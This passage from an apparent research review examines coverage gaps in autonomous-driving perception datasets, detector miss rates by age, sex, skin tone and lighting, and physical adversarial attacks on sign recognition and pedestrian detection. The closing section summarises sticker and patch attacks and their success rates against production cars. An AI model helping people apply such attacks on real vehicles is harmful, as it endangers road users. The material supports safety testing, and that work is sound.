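| Temporality | Attention to ageing, drift and updates | None | Partial | Partial |
| Traceability | Records that allow others to reconstruct how the data was used | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |
| Verifiability | Objective evaluation and machine-checkable evidence | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |

All three datasets do well on the properties a research benchmark needs, such as calibrated sensors and public evaluation code. None rates above "partial" on completeness or representativeness, the two properties that make up safety coverage. Abbaspour and colleagues explain that many publications call their data "diverse" without stating coverage targets or comparing the data with the conditions of intended use. The creators of these datasets mostly wanted to compare algorithms, so they had little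 reason to write down an ODD.

The ratings measure documentation, and a dataset can contain a condition that nobody documented. All three datasets have the same rating for completeness, yet KITTI has no night images while nuScenes and Waymo do. Better documentation might not reveal this difference either. The rubric accepts metadata checks as evidence of completeness, so a dataset could be rated "explicit" because every image has an entry for weather, even if every entry is "clear". Some ratings are also hard to follow. KITTI is rated "partial" for independence although, according to the accompanying explanation, the dataset's description reports no controls against leakage between training and test data.

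### Sample requirements that a dataset can meet without covering anything

To illustrate how developers could check a dataset, Abbaspour and colleagues write three sample requirements and apply tests to them. The first requires a test set of real recordings to contain at least 2,200 frames. At ten frames a second, 3 minutes and 40 seconds of driving would satisfy it. Even if the frames were independent and a detector made no errors on them, its true error rate could be as high as about 1 in 730, because a detector with that rate would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 2,200 frames ((1 − 1/730)^2,200 ≈ 0.05).

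The second concerns networks that assign a class to every pixel. Their training and validation data must comprise at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated. In the paper's test cases, 11,000 annotated images pass and 9,000 fail. A set of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated also fails, revealing that the labelling process missed 1,500 images. None of these cases concerns what the images show, so 10,000 annotated images of a motorway at noon would pass.

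The worked example asks reviewers to confirm that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the target ODD. They can't confirm this from the total alone, because the number needed depends on how rare the conditions are and how the images were chosen. With the invented shares used earlier for the 2,400 combinations, a random sample of 10,000 images would contain about 500 from unlit nights but an average of only 0.2 images of a wheelchair user in fog. A random sample would need 500,000 images to contain an average of ten. The 10,000-image dataset would pass verification against its written requirement but still fail validation for driving at night or in fog.

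For pedestrians, the third requirement sets a maximum occlusion of 70%. A child whose head alone shows above the bonnet of a parked car is more than 70% hidden, so the rule excludes the kind of pedestrian drivers have most trouble seeing. A ceiling may be justified, since annotators can only guess at the outline of a person who is barely visible. But Abbaspour and colleagues describe the check as enforcing "maximum safety limits", even though cars will still encounter pedestrians who are more than 70% hidden. To cover them, a requirement would have to set a minimum number of pedestrians for each band of occlusion in each kind of light.

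These are teaching examples. The same paper also describes error guessing, in which experts use their experience to name likely causes of problems, such as shadows that a network mistakes for obstacles, and then test for them. This method does examine content, but it depends on which causes the experts think of.

### Distant objects and time to collision

*Domain-centric ADAS datasets* (Diviš, Schuster and Hrúz, 2023) derives a requirement from the vehicle's task, in this case adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from whatever is ahead. The time to collision is how long two objects would take to collide if both kept their current speed and path. For a stationary obstacle, it is the distance divided by the car's speed v. A car that decelerates at a rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 7 metres per second squared, the rate used in the earlier 50 km/h example, that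 distance is about 55 metres at 100 km/h and 92.58 metres at 130 km/h, the recommended speed on German motorways. For a car travelling at 130 km/h, the time to collision with an obstacle 92.58 metres away is about 2.6 seconds.

Diviš and colleagues then counted the objects beyond 92.58 metres in six datasets, using only the front cameras.

| Dataset | Roads, as Diviš and colleagues describe them | Pedestrians beyond 92.58 m | Vehicles beyond 92.58 m |
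|---|---|---|---|
| ONCE | Urban, country, motorway | 0 | 0 |
| A2D2 | Urban, country, motorway | 0 | 4 |
| nuScenes | Urban | 6 | 2,464 |
| Lyft Level 5 | Urban | 55 | 1,574 |
| Waymo | Urban | 0 | 0 |
| KITTI | Urban | 0 | 0 |

The calculation is lenient because it assumes braking starts instantly. A delay of one second adds 36 metres at motorway speed, which raises the requirement to about 129 metres and leaves even fewer labelled objects beyond it.

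A zero count does not always indicate a coverage gap. A system for city streets does not have to stop from 130 km/h, so the counts are a poor measure of whether purely urban datasets suit their intended use. ONCE and A2D2 do include motorways, yet they have only four such vehicles between them, and the average car in A2D2 is under 19 metres away. It is unclear whether KITTI is purely urban, because two audits disagree about which roads it contains. Abbaspour and colleagues describe it as also covering rural roads and motorways.

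A missing label does not prove that the object is missing from the image. Diviš and colleagues note that Waymo's lidar data stops at 75 metres, which explains why none of the more than 760,000 labelled pedestrians in their analysis are farther away. In other cases, low camera resolution or a rule against labelling very small objects may be responsible. An unlabelled object can harm training more than an absent one. If a distant car is visible but has no box, the training algorithm treats it as background and penalises the detector for finding it. Collecting more recordings under the same labelling rules would not help.

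### Night, weather and unusual roads

According to an overview by Diviš and colleagues, KITTI contains only sunny and cloudy daytime scenes, while A2D2 and Lyft Level 5 have varied weather but no night scenes. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) tabulates driving datasets by adverse condition and concludes that several popular ones include night and rain, but fewer explicitly document fog, snow, glare or reflections from wet roads.

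A dataset that contains fog may not record how thick it is. *FogDrive* (2026), which introduces a simulated dataset with graded fog, lists no fog levels for KITTI, nuScenes or Waymo, though these may still contain a few foggy images. It also lists real fog recordings, but one set has only 101 images and another has about 13,000 frames without calibrated fog density. An engineer cannot use such data to check whether a system covers fog down to a visibility of, say, 50 metres.

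Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026) report in *Towards Safer Cities* that datasets rarely annotate exact environmental conditions and at best give a general indication. An auditor who knows the time and place of a recording can look up the weather afterwards, but the weather archives the paper suggests rely on models, which may not match what the camera recorded. Roadworks are harder to check because datasets rarely label them and no map database records where they were.

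Their own audit concerns city trucks and trams. Current perception datasets largely omit low bridges, underpasses and overhanging branches, which matter to tall vehicles. Two of the four major automotive datasets they compare were recorded from trucks, mainly or entirely on motorways. They found no large public dataset for city buses. A dataset that suits a passenger car can therefore have serious gaps for a truck on the same street, partly because the truck's camera is mounted higher and records the scene from a different angle.

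*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives a rare full breakdown of a dataset. About 84% of the data is from daytime, 9% from night and 7% from twilight. The road is dry in 70% of the data, wet in 25%, and covered in snow or ice in 5%. Motorways make up 36%, urban roads 52%, residential streets 8% and rural roads 4%. These shares follow a target based on real driving, so the dataset is representative by design. If the factors were independent, only about 18 frames in 100,000 would show a snowy or icy rural road at night, where braking distances are long and visibility is poor.

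### Children and disabled road users

Counting people by group is slower because most datasets label a person only as a pedestrian or rider. For *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023) had annotators record age, sex, skin tone and means of transport for more than 90,000 people in six datasets. They describe children, wheelchair users and riders of devices such as electric scooters as "extremely underrepresented". They also cite an earlier count in which part of BDD100K, a large American dataset, had more than three times as many light-skinned people as dark-skinned people.

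Selecting people by their size in the image probably makes children look even rarer than they are. To see attributes clearly, annotators worked only on people whose boxes covered at least 6,000 pixels (for example, 55 by 110), which excluded nearly four in five of the roughly 507,000 labelled people. At the same distance, a child 1.1 metres tall covers about 40% of the image area of an adult 1.75 metres tall, so a child has to be much closer to pass the filter. The size of this effect depends on how far away the children in each dataset were.

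Annotators also disagreed with one another. On a control group that all five labelled, the disagreement rate was 3% to 8% for age and 14% to 42% for sex, depending on the dataset. These figures are pessimistic because they count it as a disagreement when one annotator chose "unclear" and another gave a definite answer. Still, if a group makes up only 1% or 2% of a dataset, errors of a few per cent can change its count considerably. The finding that wheelchair users are very rare is more reliable than any precise share for children or women.

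A dataset with very few wheelchair users can be representative but incomplete. Article 10 of the AI Act calls for both representativeness and completeness but does not specify how to balance them. Auditors may find datasets easier to check, since the Omnibus extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain biases, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### Overlap between training and test sets

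A test set can reveal a coverage gap only if it includes conditions the training set lacks. If neither set has night images, the test score does not measure performance at night. If both come from the same streets, a model can score well by memorizing those streets. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses this problem under the heading of independence, and Abbaspour and colleagues give two common violations: splitting consecutive video frames between the training and test sets, and taking both sets entirely from the same streets, weather and traffic.

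Lilja and colleagues (2023), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, measured how much training and evaluation locations overlap in datasets used for online mapping, the task of drawing lane dividers, road edges and crossings around the car from its sensors alone. In nuScenes, 79.4% of validation samples and 85.5% of test samples were within five metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, a larger American dataset, the figures were 45.0% and 41.9%. Both datasets split their recordings by time, but the cars drove the same streets repeatedly. nuScenes covers only about five square kilometres.

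For the same reason, the number of samples is a poor guide to variety. Argoverse 2 has nearly four times as many samples as nuScenes, but when Lilja and colleagues divided the ground into 60-metre squares, its samples fell into only 1.7 times as many squares.

A network can exploit the overlap by linking a particular building or sign to the map it saw there in training, then recalling that map instead of inferring one. This matters less for detecting cars and pedestrians, because they move. Lilja and colleagues accept that splitting the data by time tests object detection fairly, because it keeps the same vehicle from appearing in the same position in both sets. Buildings and parked cars in the background could still help a detector, but the researchers did not measure this effect.

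They then redrew the splits so that training and test areas no longer overlapped, and retrained existing methods. Some lost more than 45 points of mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many map elements a method finds with how many of its findings are right. Network design choices that had looked important on the old splits made less difference on the new ones. The training sets stayed about the same size, so a shortage of samples does not explain the drop, although some of the new test streets may have been harder. For this task, at least, a model's performance depended heavily on whether its training data included the streets it was tested on.

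## Experiments on missing conditions and under-represented people

Online mapping lost accuracy on streets that were missing from the training data. Accuracy could also drop in darkness, in bad weather or for a group of people under-represented in the data, partly because a small group hardly affects the average loss that training lowers. Suppose a detector misses 30% of pedestrians in a group that makes up 2% of all cases, and 5% of everyone else. Its overall miss rate is 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 5% = 5.5%, close to the rate for everyone else, even though it misses people in the small group six times as often.

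Halving the group's miss rate to 15% would lower the overall rate by 0.3 percentage points. Cutting everyone else's from 5% to 4.7% would lower it by almost as much. The overall rate can even fall while the group's rises. If another version of the detector missed 60% of the group and 4% of everyone else, its overall miss rate would be 5.1%, which is lower than the original's. A network flexible enough to fit both groups does not have to make that trade, so the arithmetic gives a possible reason for neglect but does not prove that it occurs.

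A small group counts for less in the training loss and, as a separate problem, provides fewer examples to learn from. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, point out that people often lump the two problems together as "biased data". Giving the group more weight in the loss corrects the first problem but adds no information about what the group's members look like.

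### Pedestrian detection by skin tone, age and sex

Wilson and colleagues tested whether detectors work equally well on people with lighter and darker skin. They used BDD100K, an American driving dataset, and kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, because annotators disagreed too often about smaller ones. Crowdworkers labelled 2,724 people in the training images as lighter-skinned and 789 as darker-skinned. The researchers labelled the validation images themselves, identifying 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people. They then ran eight public detectors on the validation images. All eight were trained on MS COCO, a general collection of labelled photographs.

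The result depends on how closely a box has to fit. Fit is usually measured as the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes, divided by the total area they cover. When a score of 50% counted as a correct detection, average precision was 92.0 for lighter-skinned people and 91.4 for darker-skinned people. At 75%, it was 67.1 and 55.9. So the detectors found both groups about equally well, but their boxes fit darker-skinned people less closely. The planner can still use a loose box to recognize that somebody is there, though the box may put the person's edges in the wrong place.

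One hundred people is a small sample. Wilson and colleagues estimate that a score could be off by up to 17 points for the darker-skinned group and 8 for the lighter-skinned group, and that confirming a 5-point gap would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people. All eight detectors showed the gap at 75%, but all were tested on the same 100 people.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, ran a broader test with eight detectors on four sets of street images. They labelled 16,070 people as male or female and 20,115 as child or adult by hand. For skin tone they used existing labels for BDD100K, which covered 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people. These counts exactly match those of Wilson's training images, so this is a second measurement on people from the earlier study. The detectors missed 30.2% of lighter-skinned and 29.7% of darker-skinned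 people. This agrees with the earlier finding, because a 50% fit counted as a detection.

Miss rates varied far more by detector than by skin tone. The four general-purpose detectors missed 3% to 8% of the people in each skin-tone group, while the four designed for pedestrians missed 43% to 65%.

Miss rates differed most clearly by age. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults, and the miss rate was significantly higher for children in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The gap remained in the better detectors. Faster R-CNN, a widely used general-purpose detector, missed 26% of children and 5% of adults. Miss rates for men and women were similar overall, at 20.3% and 21.5%, but differed more at night.

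| Group | Missed by day | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter-skinned people | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker-skinned people | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The night images included only 71 children, a count inferred from the detectors' percentages, which all correspond to whole numbers out of 71. The rain images included only 20. Li and colleagues suggest that rain may reduce bias, since three of the pedestrian-specific detectors no longer showed a significant age gap in rain. But the average gap was 21.6 points in rain and 21.3 without it, and with only 20 children even a large gap can fail a significance test.

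### Size, darkness, occlusion and pose

Children made up only 3% of the people whose age Li and colleagues labelled, so scarcity in training is an obvious possible explanation for the age gap. To check for "data imbalance", they discarded up to 80% of the adults from the test images and found that the gap remained. This rules out the mix of people in the test as the cause, but it does not test the effect of scarcity in training, because they used the same trained detectors throughout.

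Size could also explain the gap, because children have smaller boxes than adults, and the pedestrians that the detectors missed had smaller boxes too. Separating size from age would require comparing a nearby child with a more distant adult whose box is equally tall. If the child were still harder to detect, size could not be the whole reason. Li and colleagues compared the distributions of box sizes but did not match individuals by size, so their data cannot show how much of the 20-point gap is due to size and how much to age.

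Darkness roughly doubled the miss rate for adults, for men and for women. The gap between children's and adults' miss rates grew from 22 percentage points by day to 25 at night, but the ratio between them fell from 2.2 to 1.7, so whether darkness made detection less fair to children depends on the measure. The gap between men and women grew from practically zero by day to 3.4 points at night, when six of the eight detectors did significantly worse on women. The study does not explain this gap. Women slightly outnumbered men in its largest set of night images, so a shortage of women in the test is not the reason. The detectors' training images could have contained too few women at night, or the men and women could have differed in clothing or distance from the camera.

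The evidence that detectors do worse on darker-skinned people in low light is weaker than some later citations suggest. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites Wilson and colleagues for 2.8% lower precision on darker-skinned people in low light. But 2.8 points is the overall gap for detectors trained on BDD100K, with day and night combined. At night the same detectors scored higher on darker-skinned people, though the night data included only 15 of them.

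Occlusion did not explain the skin-tone gap. When Wilson and colleagues removed partly hidden people, the gap at the 75% fit rose from 11.2 to 12.5 points. Occlusion does make people much harder to detect in general, and the effect depends on which part of the body is hidden. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors, including versions of YOLOv12, a general-purpose model from 2025, on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The miss rate was 21.1 points higher when a lower-body joint was hidden, 12.2 points higher for an upper-body joint, and 4.7 points higher for the head. These effects overlap, because an obstacle that hides an ankle often hides the knee and hip as well.

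The same study gives reason to doubt that rarity alone makes people hard to detect. Three-quarters of the pedestrians had straight elbows, yet the detectors missed them 4.9 percentage points more often than people with a bent elbow. The detectors missed people seen from behind least often, although this was the rarest of the three orientations. They most often missed people seen from the side, many of whom are crossing the road. Every difference kept its direction when Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the analysis on people taller than 110 pixels, so size does not explain the pattern.

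This argument is limited because the shares describe the test images, while the detectors were trained on other datasets. Straight arms are probably common in any set of street scenes, but MS COCO contains photographs of all kinds, and people in them may more often be holding something. The study also did not label age, sex or skin tone, so it does not show whether newer detectors still miss more children.

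### Training with and without a condition

All the comparisons so far test finished detectors on different people, so none of them isolates the effect of the training data.

Among experiments that vary the training data, those on darkness give the clearest evidence. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares training sets with and without night images. A detector trained only on daytime images reached a mean average precision of 31.8% at night, where a detection counted as correct if its box overlapped the labeled box by at least 50%. Every version trained on some night images did far better.

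That alone does not show how much of the difficulty comes from the missing data, because night images are also harder in themselves. *Tri-Modal Fusion Transformers for UAV-based Object Detection* (2026) also covers the reverse case, comparing three versions of a drone's detector trained on day images, night images or both, with all other settings fixed. The day version failed to generalise to night scenes, and the night version underperformed by day. If the difficulty of night images were the only cause, training on them would not have hurt performance in good light. The detector also had a thermal camera, which does not depend on visible light, but this did not make up for the missing condition. Training on both gave the best overall result, though some of that advantage may come from having more images.

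Fog and snow have had much less testing. Li and colleagues left them out because their four datasets contained too few examples. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) compares "basic" training with "augmented" training that uses an image-editing model. In fog, augmented training raised the vehicle score from 0.515 to 0.558, but the pedestrian score went from 0.277 to 0.236, a difference within the stated uncertainty. At night, the pedestrian score fell from 0.222 to 0.173. Edited pictures are a weak substitute for real fog, so these results provide little evidence about the effect of training on real recordings.

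For groups of people, the closest thing to a controlled experiment is a test in which Wilson and colleagues varied how much each group counted in training. They trained Faster R-CNN on BDD100K several times, giving darker-skinned people up to ten times their normal weight in the part of the loss that classifies objects and adjusts their boxes.

| Weight on darker-skinned people | Score, lighter-skinned | Score, darker-skinned | Gap |
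|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard) | 59.8 | 53.5 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 60.8 | 55.7 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 63.4 | 58.3 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 63.0 | 57.3 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 62.1 | 56.3 | 5.8 |

The scores are average precision at the 75% fit. The tenfold increase in weight improved the scores of both groups but hardly changed the gap between them. It should have closed most of the gap if low weight in the average had been the main cause. This is evidence against the averaging explanation in this case, but not against a shortage of examples, because reweighting adds no new people. The test also included only 100 darker-skinned people, too few to settle the matter. A decisive experiment would vary one group's share of the training pedestrians while keeping the total number fixed.

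Khoshkdahan and colleagues did change the training data, though for a different purpose. They took the small version of YOLOv12, trained on MS COCO, and trained it further on CityPersons, a set of German street scenes. When only detections with a confidence of at least 0.75 were counted, the disadvantage for people standing with their legs together fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points, and the one for people with straight elbows fell from 7.7 to 4.3. But the disadvantage for people seen from the side, compared with those seen from behind, grew from 7.7 to 11.5 points. The disadvantages therefore depended on the training images, but because CityPersons differs from MS COCO in many ways, the experiment does not show which difference was responsible.

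Broader training may make gaps in driving data less important. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception*, a survey from the robotaxi company Zoox, Sathyam and Li (2025) expect networks first trained on very large and varied datasets to adapt better to rare situations than models trained for a single task. The earlier data could include a condition missing from the driving data, so anyone testing such a network for gaps would need to know what both datasets contained.

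### Flashing emergency lights

Police cars parked with their lights on are common, but few training images show one at night. After 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles, *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Ben-Gurion University, examined how these lights affect object detectors. The researchers put emergency lights bought online on ordinary cars, filmed the cars with the cameras of seven driver-assistance products and ran four public detectors on the footage.

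In a recording from the front camera of a Tesla Model 3, the detectors recognised the car with a confidence above 0.9 while the lights were off. When the lights were on, the confidence fluctuated and at times fell below 0.4. The confidence of one detector, SSD, fell from 0.98 to 0.03 between two frames of Tesla footage. A car's score can therefore be below the detection threshold in one frame and above it again in another. Three tracking programs did not compensate for the missed detections.

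The detectors' confidence fluctuated in time with the lights. With one set of lights, it rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, the same rhythm that a light sensor recorded in the laboratory. Feldman and colleagues also filmed a car every 15 minutes as daylight faded. Faster R-CNN's lowest confidence was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in complete darkness. Confidence stayed high when there was enough daylight or the lights were off, so the problem was mainly the combination of darkness and flashing.

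BDD100K lacked night images of active emergency lights, so the researchers added artificial flare to about 27,500 of its night images. They made one version with a short program and another with a generative network. They then retrained three detectors on each version and tested them on real YouTube videos.

| Detector and training | Average confidence | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, original | 0.63 | 71% | 44% |
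| Faster R-CNN, flare from program | 0.80 | 91% | 76% |
| Faster R-CNN, flare from network | 0.75 | 85% | 64% |
| YOLOv3, original | 0.50 | 51% | 33% |
| YOLOv3, flare from program | 0.54 | 89% | 1% |
| YOLOv3, flare from network | 0.54 | 52% | 40% |
| SSD, original | 0.49 | 47% | 31% |
| SSD, flare from program | 0.40 | 27% | 15% |
| SSD, flare from network | 0.31 | 13% | 7% |

Faster R-CNN improved a lot, which suggests that the flare had not destroyed the information needed to recognise the car. SSD got worse with both versions. For YOLOv3, the benefit depended on the threshold. With the program's flare, far more detections passed a threshold of 0.5, but almost none passed 0.7.

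Even the success with Faster R-CNN does not clearly show that the missing lights were the cause. The original detectors were trained on MS COCO, so retraining added tens of thousands of driving scenes as well as flare. Without a detector retrained on the same BDD100K images minus the flare, we can't tell how much the driving scenes contributed. The table also reports only confidence, so a detector that had become more confident about everything would score well.

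Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detector or the crash footage, and they don't claim to have explained the crashes. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, told them it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing lights. The condition is easy to create on purpose, since anyone can buy the lights and switch them on beside a dark road.

### From missed frames to a late stop

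Missing a pedestrian in one frame matters to them only if it delays braking. For example, a tracker running at ten frames a second might confirm a person only after detecting them in three consecutive frames. If misses were independent from frame to frame and occurred at the average rates Li and colleagues measured, confirmation would take an average of 0.53 seconds for an adult and 1.06 seconds for a child. A car at 50 km/h covers about 7 metres in that extra half-second.

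Suppose the person first comes into view 22 metres ahead. With the adult's average delay, the car travels 7.3 metres before it brakes and another 13.8 metres while braking at 7 metres per second squared, so it stops just under a metre short of the person. With the child's delay, it travels 14.8 metres before braking, which leaves only 7.2 metres to stop, and it hits the child at about 34 km/h. If the person were 30 metres ahead, the car would stop in time even with the extra half-second of delay.

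In practice, misses are correlated across frames because a child who is too small or too well hidden in one frame is usually still so in the next. This can make the delay much longer. The delay could also be shorter, because the average miss rates include people far from the camera, and a child 22 metres away fills more of the image than most of them. Radar or lidar may also detect the child first. The half-second therefore illustrates how a difference in miss rates can delay braking, but it is not an estimate of how often this happens.

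A car that detects all pedestrians equally early can still treat them unequally if its braking decisions are biased. Human drivers are known to yield differently depending on a pedestrian's race and gender, and a car could inherit this bias. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) tests general-purpose language models on whether they let pedestrians cross.

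## Attack tests on road signs and object detectors

Flashing emergency lights confuse detectors unintentionally. An attacker can confuse one deliberately by finding a pattern it handles badly, printing it and putting it beside the road. Tests since 2017 give a fair idea of how often this works but much less of why, because nearly all of them attack a finished model without varying its training data.

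### Attack goals and attacker knowledge

A hiding attack makes a camera system miss a real object, such as a stop sign or a pedestrian. An appearing attack makes it report an object that is not there, and a misclassification attack makes it mislabel a real object, such as a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A car that misses a stop sign may enter a junction without slowing, and a car that detects a false one may brake hard in moving traffic.

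The difficulty of an attack depends on what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's design and weights and can calculate which changes to an image would cause errors. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither. The attacker can send the target model many images and observe its outputs, but this requires a lot of access. Alternatively, the attacker can develop the pattern on a different model, called a surrogate, and hope that it also causes errors in the target, an effect researchers call transfer.

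Researchers disagree about whether attack tests for cars should assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the model. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, assumed full knowledge, partly because an attacker might reverse-engineer a close approximation of a car's model. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, see no effective general way to reverse-engineer commercial systems, so they regard transfer as the realistic threat.

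A printed pattern also has to work through a camera. An attack on a stored image can adjust each pixel by a tiny amount, but a car photographs a sign from changing distances and angles, in varying light, and perhaps through a dirty lens. Fine detail disappears when the sign covers only a few pixels. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, and the attacker cannot control the background. The pattern therefore has to work across a range of views, which generally makes it bold enough for people to notice. Eykholt and colleagues made theirs look like graffiti so that drivers would not find it suspicious.

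### Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt and colleagues attacked two sign classifiers they had built. They trained one on LISA, a dataset of American road signs. LISA contains 47 kinds of sign, but the number of images of each varies so much that they used only the 17 most common. This classifier correctly identified 91% of the test images.

In the road test, researchers fixed a smartphone to a car, drove towards a stop sign from about 75 metres away at up to 20 mph, and ran the classifier on every tenth frame of the video. The classifier recognised the clean sign every time. When the sign had black and white stickers on it, the classifier mistook it for a 45 mph speed limit sign in 84.8% of the frames. A similar attack on the other classifier, trained mainly on German signs, succeeded in 87.5% of the frames.

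In this test, the researchers cropped the sign out of each frame by hand, so the classifier only had to name the sign, whereas a real car must also find it. When they cropped less precisely, the stickers still made the LISA classifier output the intended label in an average of 70% of cases, and a wrong label of any kind in 90%.

A detector has to find the sign as well as name it. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on footage from an earlier version of the study. Both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones, though the paper gives no detection rates. Lu and colleagues suggest that imprecise bounding boxes help detectors resist the attack, because the pattern appears in a different place within each box. The classifiers had also used images of only 32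 × 32 pixels, in which fewer pixels need to change. Lu and colleagues also wrote that nobody had shown a physical pattern that could fool a detector, but Eykholt and colleagues soon reported that an improved version of their method fooled YOLO.

Stop signs were among the common classes in the classifier's training data, and it recognised clean ones in every frame, so a shortage of stop signs does not explain its errors. The training data lacked this particular sticker pattern, but so did the training data of the detectors that Lu and colleagues tested, and those detectors still recognised the signs. The pattern's absence was therefore not enough to cause the errors, and it also mattered that the attacker had fitted the pattern to one set of weights.

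The training data may still have had too few defaced signs. Eykholt and colleagues compared their stickers only with clean signs, so their results don't show whether this was the case. A further test could put ordinary graffiti, the same size as the stickers, on the sign. If the classifier failed on that too, training it on more pictures of defaced signs might help.

### Commercial sign recognition

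*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. Wang and colleagues examined whether such successes are typical by testing four unnamed cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years with stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs, and one, called C2, recognised both.

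They reproduced three published hiding attacks, RP₂ (from Eykholt and colleagues), SIB and FTE. They developed each attack on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and tested each version on the five pairs of car and sign, for a total of 30 tests of three runs each. Two tests succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 failed in all three. The success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to unfamiliar models.

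The reported rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. FTE, which had the highest rate at 89.8%, fooled none of the cars, while RP₂, which had the lowest at 18.9%, was one of the two attacks that succeeded. Both successes were against C2's recognition of stop signs.

Each test had only three runs, so an attack that works half the time would fail all three in one case out of eight. But if many of the attacks worked about half the time, some tests should have had mixed results, and none did. The tests also covered only sunny afternoons on an empty rooftop car park at 5 mph, but no map contained the signs there, so the cars could not have looked them up.

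Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four brands, and models from the same brand may not use the same system.

### The effect of remembering signs

One possible reason for the low success rate is that many cars keep signs in memory. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, removed it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as though the sign were there. They had stored the sign's type and position, and cleared this information only after passing the spot.

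Storing detected signs in memory makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. Suppose the car has m opportunities to store a sign as it approaches, and an attack works at each one independently with probability f. A hiding attack has to work every time, so it succeeds with probability f^m. An appearing attack has to work only once, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − f)^m. With f = 50% and m = 5, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and appearing 97%.

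In the researchers' own measurements, RP₂ hid the stop sign in an average of 56.8% of frames on a detector the attacker fully knew. Its estimated success rate over a whole approach to the sign was only 6.6%, mainly because the pattern worked in just 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. Across six detectors unfamiliar to the attacker, the three attacks succeeded in an average of 39.1% of frames but only 12.6% of approaches. SIB also has an appearing version, which had an estimated success rate of 64.2% on unfamiliar detectors.

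These estimates multiply the success rates at different distances as if they were independent. But the sign and the light stay much the same during one approach, so failures probably cluster, and the true success rate for hiding could be higher. The slow test speed also made the attack harder, because it had to keep working for much longer than it would on a road. Covering 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph.

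Memory cannot explain the differences between the four cars, because the only car fooled, C2, has it, and the one car without it resisted all six attacks. The researchers did not try appearing attacks on the cars, so the 6.7% does not cover the type of attack that memory should make easier.

It is unknown whether missing training data made C2 vulnerable, because its manufacturer does not publish the model or the data. C2 still recognised the attacked speed-limit signs, which may be because its stop-sign data was weaker or because the attacks differed. The surrogates for stop signs were trained on MS COCO, and those for speed limits on a dataset of American road signs. Wang and colleagues offer other possible explanations for the car's vulnerability, such as tuning to avoid false alarms or the delay before newer designs reach production cars.

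### Patches that hide pedestrians

Average precision can overstate how well an attack on pedestrian detection works. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that a patch can ruin a detector's average precision without hiding anyone. If the detector draws several partial boxes around a person, or one box around the upper body, none may overlap the correct box enough to count as a correct detection. The score then falls even though the boxes would still give a car reason to stop.

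They therefore count an attack as successful only if at least one person in the image has no overlapping box at all. They consider only people the same detector found before the patch was added, so its ordinary misses do not count. This criterion is easier to meet in images with more people. If a patch hid each person with a probability of 10%, independently, it would succeed on 41% of images with five people.

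Cao and colleagues developed each patch on a single surrogate detector using low-resolution photographs, then pasted it digitally onto every person in other images. The table compares their method, P³A, with an earlier one, T-SEA, and with a patch of random noise. Both attack methods used YOLOv2 as the surrogate. The figures are averages over eight datasets, seven of them from driving. All the detectors date from 2020 or earlier.

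| Detector attacked | Random patch | T-SEA | P³A |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 17.0% | 36.2% | 50.2% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 20.8% | 51.0% | 55.5% |
| YOLOv4 | 18.2% | 23.2% | 31.2% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 23.1% | 44.1% | 50.5% |
| YOLOv5 | 22.1% | 31.7% | 35.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 23.1% | 26.0% | 47.5% |
| SSD | 18.2% | 35.2% | 49.5% |

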